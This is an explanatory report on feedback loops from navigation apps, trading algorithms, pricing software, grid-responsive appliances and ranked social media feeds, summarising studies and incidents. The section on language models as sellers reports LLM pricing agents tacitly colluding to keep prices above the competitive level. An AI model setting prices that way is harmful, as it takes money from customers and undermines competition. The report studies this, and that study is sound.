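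Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, modelled two routes with limited capacity, where some drivers follow an app and the rest have fixed habits. They found that the app users' choices can also cause a queue to keep growing outside the network, even when it has room for everyone.

Suppose 3,000 drivers an hour choose between two routes that can each take 2,000 an hour, and an app recommends Route 1 because it is quicker even when full. If every driver follows the app, the queue at the entrance to Route 1 grows by 1,000 cars an hour while Route 2 is empty. If the drivers without the app split evenly between the routes, a queue forms whenever more than a third of all drivers follow the advice.

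The advice never changes because travel time in this model depends only on how full each route is and excludes the wait at the entrance. Toso and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation of individual vehicles. However, a real service also receives data from phones in the queue, so it would probably start recommending Route 2 before the queue grew very long.

### Leonia's closed streets

In other models that Toso and colleagues review, wider use of apps reduces traffic on main roads but fills residential streets with through traffic. The best-known complaint came from Leonia, a New Jersey borough a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Drivers had used Leonia as a detour for decades. By early 2018, the police chief, Tom Rowe, was blaming Waze and similar apps for an influx of traffic, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018).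 The apps were sending thousands of cars a day through the town, which had 18 police officers.

In January 2018 Leonia closed about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours unless they had business there. Rowe told the Butler Eagle that Waze had changed its map to show the closures. Brazeal (2018) reported in *Roads for Residents Only* that the streets became calmer, but that shops complained of losing customers and parents driving children to school said they were being stopped. The borough's attorney said in News 12 New Jersey's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid* that Leonia never enforced the ordinance. If so, the signs and the altered maps probably calmed the streets without any fines.

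In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, the New Jersey judge Bariso (2018) explained that he had declared the closures void in August because they affected a state road and the borough had not obtained the state's approval. Leonia passed new versions, but the state's transport commissioner rejected them. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division (2022), upheld the rejection in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*.

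The commissioner's reasons cast doubt on the usual account of Leonia. The state's traffic counts showed complicated rush-hour traffic, but did not show that it came from drivers leaving the highways and cutting through local streets to reach the bridge. Leonia's case relied heavily on a 1998 report, written before navigation apps existed. The 2022 ruling does not date the state's counts, so they may not cover the traffic Rowe complained about. It also does not separate drivers following an app from those who had always known the detour, and without that breakdown nobody can say how much of the traffic the apps caused.

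Kelcie Ralph, an urban planner at Rutgers University, proposed a different remedy in *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018). Narrower streets, diverters and one-way rules would slow the trip through town, and the apps would then stop recommending it. Because this would change the speeds the services measure, it would not depend on the companies' cooperation or on the police.

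Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Navigation Reduces Route Diversity and Amplifies Emissions Inequality in Cities*, describe a case like Leonia's in the Italian mountains in October 2024, when drivers who followed Google Maps around a motorway queue ended up in severe jams in the villages.

### Commercial services in three Italian cities

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome to study how navigation services affect traffic across a whole city. They used GPS records from private cars to estimate where people were travelling, and requested routes for those trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom options. They then ran the trips in SUMO, an open-source simulator that models each vehicle's movement through junctions, traffic lights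 and queues.

The researchers raised the share of drivers following a service from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, choosing the followers at random and repeating each simulation ten times. The remaining drivers took an imperfect version of the fastest route, which the simulator produced by multiplying each road's expected travel time by a random number between 1 and 5.

As more drivers followed a service's route advice, traffic converged on fewer roads. Route diversity, which counts the road segments that at least one vehicle used, rose by about 1 per cent at most while adoption was low, then began to fall somewhere between 25 and 50 per cent adoption. The main roads, which make up about 6 per cent of the network, accounted for a growing share of the emissions.

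| City | Change in route diversity at full adoption | Main roads' share of CO2, from no adoption to full adoption | Adoption with the lowest CO2 in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | −11.8% to −14.3% | 17.6% to 36.3% | 70–80% |
| Milan | −3.8% to −6.9% | 9.9% to 26.4% | 60–70% for Mapbox and Bing, 100% for the others |
| Rome | −9.7% to −14.3% | 26.0% to 33.7% | 20–70%, depending on the service |

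In light traffic, most services reduced emissions. In heavy traffic, the effect depended on the city and on how many drivers used the services. Google Maps and the TomTom options cut emissions in Milan by 19 to 22 per cent when everyone used them. In Rome, even at the best level of adoption, emissions fell by only 3.3 per cent on average, and four of the six options eventually raised emissions above what they would have been without navigation services, by 9.1 per cent with Bing. TomTom's eco-routing, which weighs fuel use against travel time, followed the same pattern as the others.

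Cornacchia and colleagues then looked for the mechanism on an artificial grid of identical streets. When all vehicles had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling even as the routes converged, but when two streams crossed in the middle of the grid, emissions fell and then levelled off. Concentrating traffic therefore seems to do most harm where different streams need the same junctions.

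The effect also depends on a city's layout. In Florence the services moved traffic onto a main road with spare room, and in Rome onto roads that were already busy. Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) scored trips in 56 cities by how many reasonably quick routes they have and how little those routes overlap, in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*. Rome scored 6.4 out of 10, against an average of 7.5, partly because so many routes use its ring road. Trips with hardly any distinct alternatives were badly congested 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for trips with the most alternatives. This is a correlation, and it appeared only in severe congestion.

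The main weakness of the three-city simulation is that its services do not respond to the traffic their advice creates. The researchers requested routes for future dates so that the services would answer from typical traffic and ignore any accidents or roadworks on the day of the request. As a result, when a recommended road jams in the simulation, the service keeps recommending it.

Cornacchia and colleagues think that real feedback would concentrate traffic further, and that their figures are probably underestimates. But feedback could also spread traffic out, since a service that detected a jam would send some drivers elsewhere. This may be why traffic in the simulation moved to the main roads, while Leonia and the Italian villages complained about drivers leaving those roads.

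### Google's estimate for Salt Lake City

Google's own researchers reported clearer benefits. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) also used SUMO, reconstructing traffic in Salt Lake City from 7 am to 7 pm on one day in December 2020. They took drivers' usual routes from the location records of Google users who had agreed to share them, and checked the simulated traffic against the city's road sensors. For each hour, they randomly picked as many vehicles as had requested directions from Google Maps, and gave each the fastest route based on simulated speeds updated every ten minutes. The other vehicles kept their usual routes.

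The rerouted vehicles cut their travel time by 6.5 per cent and their CO2 emissions by 1.7 per cent on average. Those whose route actually changed cut them by 12.5 and 3.4 per cent.

These figures count only the drivers who received the advice. In the Braess example with 1,000 informed drivers, the same method would give a saving of 23 per cent, even though the average over all drivers had not changed. Arora and colleagues publish no travel times for the other vehicles, so we cannot tell from their result whether travel in Salt Lake City became faster overall. It may well have, since traffic was light during the pandemic and in the Italian simulations navigation usually helped on quiet roads.

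The effect of route advice depends on the share of drivers who follow it. Arora and colleagues tested only one level of use for each hour and did not publish those levels. In Rome, Google Maps did best at 40 per cent adoption but raised emissions by 2.2 per cent at high adoption, so two studies of the same service in the same city could reach opposite conclusions if they tested different adoption levels. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings once traffic returned to normal. The Italian results support that expectation only while adoption stays below the point where the benefits begin to shrink.

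Both sets of figures come from simulations, and the simulated trip times in Salt Lake City had a typical error of 17 per cent outside the peak and 25 per cent during it. These errors make the exact size of the 6.5 per cent saving uncertain, but they do not cancel it, because they affect the trips both with and without advice. Google has since tested rerouting on real drivers in ten cities, an experiment this report covers later.

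The baselines also differ. Some drivers in Google's baseline were probably using navigation already, which would understate the savings. In the Italian baseline nobody uses it, and the savings depend on how badly the simulated drivers choose their own routes. The Italian results were similar with smaller and larger random errors, but no one has recent records of a large city without navigation apps to check either baseline against.

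Google also had a commercial interest in a favourable result, and all the study's authors worked there. Several of their choices still made the estimate more cautious, such as giving advice only before departure and leaving out unrealistic trips that might have inflated the savings. The more serious problem is that outsiders cannot repeat the study without Google's location data. Cornacchia and colleagues published their code and simulation results, but had to leave out the routes because the companies' terms of use forbid sharing them. They also could not include Waze, the app that Leonia blamed, because it offered no public way to request routes.

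## What happens when machines trade and set prices against each other?

Trading and pricing programs affect one another through prices, much as drivers who follow the same route advice affect one another through the speed of traffic. Each program observes prices and also changes them, and this loop can repeat thousands of times before anyone checks the result.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent down. The FuturICT proposal cited this episode, known as the flash crash, as a warning. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* traced the crash to one very large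 sale on a day when investors were already worried about European debt.

A mutual fund company wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall in price. It set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies, worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' timeline.

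| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. |
| 2:32–2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts. Fast traders, long-term buyers and arbitrageurs absorb the first of them, then the price falls rapidly. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
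| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price. |

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares by buying cheap E-mini futures and selling the underlying shares.

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the program sold faster as trading volume rose. Its own sales helped to raise the volume, because fast traders who bought a contract soon sold it on, and each resale counted as new trading. As an invented example, suppose that the program keeps its sales at 9 per cent of all trading, and that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever it does. If nobody resells, the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract it sells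 changes hands five more times within the minute, it settles at about 1,960. With eleven resales there is no equilibrium, and the program sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts. In every case, a lower limit on the price would have given the loop some damping feedback.

### Cause or amplifier?

Many people blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little overnight. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this using every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They identified the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a large position, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounted for 34 per cent of trading on the three days before the crash and 29 per cent on the day itself.

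The fast traders do not seem to have caused the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour. Researchers measured, second by second, how traders' holdings moved with the price. While the price fell, this relationship changed significantly for the slower intermediaries but not for the 16 fast accounts. The fast traders also lacked the capacity to absorb the 75,000 contracts on offer, as they never held more than about 4,000. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought.

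The fast traders did add to the fall. Shortly before the pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts they had recently bought, and the price dropped further as they sold. They also normally trade just ahead of price changes. On the days before the crash, they usually made 34 per cent of the purchases that took up an existing offer to sell, but 58 per cent of the last such purchases before the price rose.

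High-frequency traders could have made the fall worse without changing their behaviour, because a strategy that does little harm while buyers are plentiful can speed up a fall once buyers are scarce. The test cannot show how far the price would have dropped without that strategy, and Kirilenko and colleagues did not draw a causal conclusion from it. Their agreement with the regulators is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the same research.

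Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in an article also called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence for another cause, a breakdown in arbitrage between markets that left the seller with only the few buyers in the E-mini market. In 2015 the US government blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. His orders may have added to the pressure, but the fund company's sale and the shortage of buyers can explain the fall without them.

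The seller also used an automated program, though a far simpler one than the fast traders used. Most likely, this program set off the fall in a nervous market and the fast traders amplified it.

### Trading halts

The five-second pause came from a safeguard that the futures exchange already had. During it, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, and the recovery began soon afterwards. A single pause is weak evidence, but the timing suggests that buyers needed only a moment to return. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in the share markets.

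After the crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced rules that stopped all trading for an hour if the Dow Jones fell by 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell by 400, according to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*. The flash crash of 2010 did not trigger the rules then in force. Under the present rules, set out in NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent from the previous day's close, unless the fall comes near the end of the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. According to TD Ameritrade, such halts took effect on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

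Halts for single shares are newer. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), exchanges first tried a pause for individual shares after the flash crash, and in 2011 proposed the "limit up-limit down" plan to replace it. The plan sets a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, so a share that has averaged $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best bid rises to the upper limit, and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

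According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), shares and funds reached a price limit 97,195 times in 2025, and trading paused 10,763 times, 22.5 per cent more than in 2024. The exchanges' committee saw no need to adjust the price bands, but its comparison of the two years' counts cannot show how prices would have moved without the pauses. A known limit may hasten a fall if traders hurry to sell before trading stops, as depositors hurried to withdraw their money from Merton's bank.

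The rules now have to cover the night as well, because several exchanges have permission to trade 23 hours a day. In August 2026 the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved price bands of at least 20 per cent either way for trading between 9 pm and 4 am. The exchanges expected to start using them on 6 December 2026. Trading does not pause automatically when a share hits a night-time band, but an exchange can stop trading in the share for the rest of the night.

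### Learning not to undercut

Pricing programs in shops and on websites usually work more slowly than trading programs, and the worry is that prices settle too high. Economists compare prices with the competitive level, at which no seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. Like drivers in a user equilibrium, sellers at that level could all do better by acting together, and they would do best jointly at the monopoly price. Competition law generally forbids sellers to agree on a higher price, but how it applies is less clear if their programs reach one without any agreement.

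Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can do this. They put two sellers with similar but not identical products in a simulated market. Each seller used Q-learning, a standard method in which a program learns from trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The situation *s* was the pair of prices in the previous round. For every situation and every price *p* it could charge, a program stored an estimate *Q*(*s*, *p*) of all the profit to come. After each round it updated one entry:

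new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best *Q* in the new situation)

Here *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and *δ* is the weight on the future, 0.95 in the main experiments. The programs often tried prices at random at first, then did so less and less. They had no information about the market or each other's methods, and could communicate only through their prices.

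After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs' profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The profits below, calculated from the formula for this market, show why neither program had a reason to undercut the other. They are per 1,000 potential customers and assume that each item costs 1.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
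|---|---|---|
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.93 | 337 | 337 |
| A undercuts at 1.66, B stays at 1.93 | 412 | 200 |
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 223 | 223 |

If B never reacted, A would gain 75 in every round by undercutting. But if B cuts its price in response, so that both charge 1.47 for one round before going back to 1.93, A gains 75 once and then loses 114. Undercutting doesn't pay for a seller that values next round's profit at least two thirds as much as this round's. A seller that ignores the future would always undercut, and prices would end up at 1.47.

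To check that the programs had learned such a rule, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to about where they had started. Nobody had programmed this punishment, so it is hard to dismiss the high prices as a failure to learn.

Other researchers have found, however, that the result depends on details such as how long the programs keep experimenting. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning methods in pairs, with each pair selling identical products. The market was harsher than Calvano's, because a seller with a slightly lower price got every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended near the competitive price. Pairs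 of programs that learned only from their own results typically needed about 600,000 rounds to get there, which is more than a year at one round a minute.

High prices can also come from a mistake. A seller that ignores its rival's prices may raise its own just as the rival happens to do the same, lose few customers, and conclude that customers don't mind paying more. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) proves that prices still reach the competitive level if such sellers keep varying their prices at random. With too little variation, prices can settle almost anywhere, including near the monopoly price. A seller earns more if it tracks its rival's prices, so it has a reason to stop ignoring them. The model assumes that every seller picks the price that looks best for the next round, so the proof does not cover programs that have learned to punish rivals.

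### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the software affected margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. They did not know which stations had bought the software or when, so they inferred it from structural breaks, which are sudden, lasting changes, in measures that should shift when a program takes over pricing from a manager, such as how often the price changes. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method, though it must have misclassified some stations.

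A simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters would mislead, because a station may buy the software in response to local conditions that also affect its margin, such as a new rival across the road. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that changes a station's chance of adoption but should have no other connection with its margin. A station is more likely to use the software if its head office has adopted it, whatever is happening on the station's street. The method would fail if head offices changed something else at the same time that also affected margins, such as their general approach to pricing.

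Adopting pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations to predict demand, stations without competitors should also have gained, and so should a single adopter in a two-station market.

Assad and colleagues could observe the stations' prices but not the software behind them, so their results do not show whether the programs learned to punish each other, as Calvano's did, or just responded quickly. Speed is the simpler explanation. If both stations can respond to a price cut within minutes, neither wins many customers by cutting first, even if the programs follow fixed rules.

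### Language models as sellers

Pricing agents built on large language models do not need a long training period. The user describes the business in a written instruction, and the model sets a price based on recent history. Sara Fish and colleagues put agents based on GPT-4 in Calvano's market and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars, though the plans may not show how the model chose its prices.

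Fish and colleagues gave both sellers the same kind of agent, which is unlikely in a real market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the openly available model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
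|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The punishment mechanism explains several of these results. A short-sighted seller takes the 75 and ignores the 114. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably tell when to punish. The second result also suggests that keeping rivals' price data apart would lower prices, which matters for competition policy. Keppo and colleagues connect this result with the US government's case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords.

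Three sellers kept prices higher than two, although economists expect agreement to be harder with more sellers. One reason may be that prices had more room to rise. In Calvano's market the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the competitive one with two sellers and 54 per cent above it with four. With four or five sellers, the difficulty of coordinating seems to have outweighed the extra room for prices to rise.

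However, differences between sellers do not always help customers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers with the cheapest models from four providers (Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek). When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the possible extra profit, Gemini sellers 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers captured none, because they raised prices so far above the monopoly level that they drove customers away.

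Markets with a mix of models were on average no less collusive than markets with a single model. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, pushed prices up, while adding Claude, which tended to follow rivals' price cuts, pushed them down. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini raised the price, but DeepSeek profited most by charging a few cents less. A regulator that penalised the seller that raised prices first would therefore not penalise the one that profited most.

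Keppo and colleagues broke coordination between sellers by changing the sellers' goals, what they could see, or whether they used a language model at all. Using a language model from another provider or of another size worked much less reliably. Buying software from competing suppliers would therefore not be enough to keep prices competitive.

How a company connects the model to its shop may matter as much as the model itself. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents kept prices high, even with identical products, when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price each round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only a summary of their own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose a range of prices with a probability for each. The summary hid the rival's individual moves, and failed attempts at high prices led the agent to try lower ones.

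All of this comes from laboratory markets where no new competitors enter and shoppers don't remember bad deals. Lee also used small models with their reasoning set to the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently. Delta Air Lines says it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but such uses are too recent for researchers to repeat the German study on them.

### Appliances that wait for cheap power

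Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, which is difficult when much of the supply comes from wind and sun. One remedy is to lower the price when supply is plentiful and raise it when supply is scarce, so that washing machines, heaters and cars draw power when it is cheap. If consumers behaved like one average consumer, this would smooth out the fluctuations. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2015), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated many separate consumers who all responded to the same changing price. They found that small price changes could synchronise these consumers and cause large swings in demand, so that the market amplified the fluctuations it was meant to reduce.

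Suppose that 100 washing machines become ready every hour and each starts once power costs 20 cents or less. The price stays at 21 cents for six hours and drops to 19 in the seventh. None start for six hours, then 700 start together, so a two-cent drop has produced seven times the usual demand. If the price then jumps in response, the next machines wait and a new queue forms. Demand would be much smoother if owners chose different limits, but people often keep the one the manufacturer set.

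Field evidence on thermostats shows a similar effect. Using records from homes in New York State, Zachary Lee and Max Zhang (2022) found in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* that many thermostats, often on their default schedules, lowered the heating overnight and turned it up again at about the same time in the morning. They estimated that this would raise peak demand considerably if the homes had electric heating. The thermostats saved energy for each household, but the harm to the grid would come from so many turning the heating up at once.

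In a Canadian field experiment, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024, *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*) offered some electric car drivers cheaper electricity at off-peak times. The drivers moved their charging into the cheap hours, but so many charged at once that they created new, larger "shadow peaks", which overloaded local equipment more often. When a central system scheduled the charging instead, it avoided these peaks, and drivers accepted it well.

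Since 2022, regulations in Great Britain have required new home car chargers to wait a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before starting or stopping in response to a signal. This protects the grid against a sudden jump in demand. It would do little about a shadow peak, because cars that charge for several hours would still be charging at the same time after the delay.

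## Do social media feeds change the people they learn from?

A social media feed is different for each user, so over weeks or months it can change what a person reads, whom they follow and perhaps what they think. Early feeds were chronological, showing posts from the accounts a person followed with the newest first. Most large platforms now use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to react to them.

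### How engagement ranking works

The software gathers posts a user might see, some from accounts they follow and some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability of each kind of reaction to each post. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). For each post, the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, then puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

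Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An angry political post has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. The post appears above the photo, although people are four times as likely to like the photo.

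If the user replies to the political post, even to complain, the reply becomes training data and the model raises its estimate for similar posts. The platform learns much less about posts it ranked too low for the user to see, just as the heating control learned nothing about bedtimes in a warm house.

Ranking also affects later feeds by changing whom people follow and what they write. Users can only follow accounts they come across, and the accounts they follow supply much of their later feed. People who want an audience can see which of their posts do well and write more like them. Clicks can change a feed within a day, but follows and writing habits probably take much longer to do so.

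In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 US Twitter users: the first ten in the ranked feed and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The users rated every post without knowing which set it came from. The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Readers were also less keen to see the political posts in the ranked set than those in the chronological set. A reply is therefore a poor sign that somebody wants more of the same. The ratings only measure how people felt just after reading a post, and those feelings may not last.

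### The songs that won by chance

Feedback of this kind doesn't need a sophisticated model. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited about 14,000 people to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", which also showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

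Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so only chance and the influence of earlier visitors could make them differ. The worlds ended up very different, and one song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts finished first in one world and 40th in another. Hits were bigger, and failures worse, than among visitors who saw no counts. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. When the researchers listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over the page, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

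Salganik and Watts later showed visitors false counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular. The false popularity gradually became real for most songs, a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind Merton described. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

A ranked feed replaces the experiment's download count with a prediction, which depends partly on the reactions a post has already had. The experiment ran eight worlds in parallel, but a real platform has only one history, so nobody can tell from an account's record whether it needed early luck to reach a million followers.

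### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feed can change political opinions. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between "For you", its ranked feed, and "Following", which was chronological. This meant the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help, by paying people to use one setting or the other.

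They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one, so the study was in effect two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on and one that switched it off. The first row of the table is an average score out of 100 for how much priority people gave to issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are percentages of people.

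| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Find the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Have no positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
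| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised Republican priorities by 4.7 points and moved the other two opinions in the same direction. Switching it off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own political side and about the other.

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feed had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The P values for the differences between the first two columns are between 0.009 and 0.025. Any one of these differences could be a fluke, especially as the survey asked about many things. To guard against this, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with a P value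 of 0.004. The effect is real but small, putting the average person who switched the algorithm on higher on the index than about 55 per cent of those who didn't.

The change came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, perhaps because people are easier to persuade of something they are already inclined to believe.

Some participants also let a browser extension record the first 100 posts that each feed would show them. News organisations wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the ranked one, while political activists wrote 22 per cent and 27 per cent. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one, and liberal posts made up 32.0 per cent and 33.0 per cent. The average post had 2,781 likes in the chronological feed and 13,212 in the ranked one.

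Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that X did not necessarily favour conservatives on purpose. He said the software promotes whatever engages people, which in that place and year happened to be more conservative. The figures for likes fit this view. So does an older study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. But the experiment compared the two feeds as X had built them, so it cannot separate the company's choices from its users' tastes.

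### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between the two experiments by whom people follow. As an invented example, suppose that a woman follows 100 accounts that post equally often, 15 of them conservative. The ranked feed also shows her posts by people she doesn't follow, and over seven weeks this leads her to follow ten more accounts, nine of them conservative. If she then returns to the chronological feed, she still sees posts from those ten accounts, and the conservative share of her feed has risen from 15 to 22 per cent (24 of 110 accounts).

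Most participants who switched the algorithm off had presumably gone through this process long before the study began. Switching it off removed strangers' posts from their feeds, but they still followed the same accounts. The basic theory of performative prediction leaves out such lasting effects.

The data support this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on were more likely to start following conservative accounts, and those who switched it off did not unfollow them. The researchers also compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed with those of people who had not. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent, higher for those who had used the ranked feed. There was no such difference before the experiment.

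The table also shows that after seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along (42.5 against 43.3 on policy priorities, and 40.9 against 41.0 on Zelensky). This is what one would expect if the ranked feed changes opinions fairly quickly and the change then levels off. However, the comparison is not randomised, because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study.

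The main weakness of this explanation is that users had chosen their own settings. Only a quarter had left X's default, and they were older, better educated and more frequent users. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the samples to match on such characteristics and still found an effect only from switching the ranked feed on. But they could not rule out that people who seek out the chronological setting differ in personality and so respond differently to a ranked feed.

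The evidence about whom people follow is also thin. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. With about 280 people in each group, the difference between 8.0 and 11.7 per cent is about ten people. No group in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, which would have been the most direct test.

Other experiments have changed which accounts people follow. The preprint *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* describes two field experiments on Twitter/X, with 494 and 1,133 participants. Users given an incentive to unfollow highly partisan influencers felt 23.5 per cent better about the other party than a control group did, an effect that lasted at least six months. This supports the idea that the accounts people follow have lasting effects on them. It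 also suggests that these accounts can affect how people feel about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues did not find this effect, perhaps because their participants had added only a few highly partisan accounts.

Experiments in which people left a platform provide similar but weaker evidence. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarized, and another from 2020 in which the effect on voting fell short of the study's own threshold. Leaving a platform removes the accounts people follow as well as the ranking, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the ranking.

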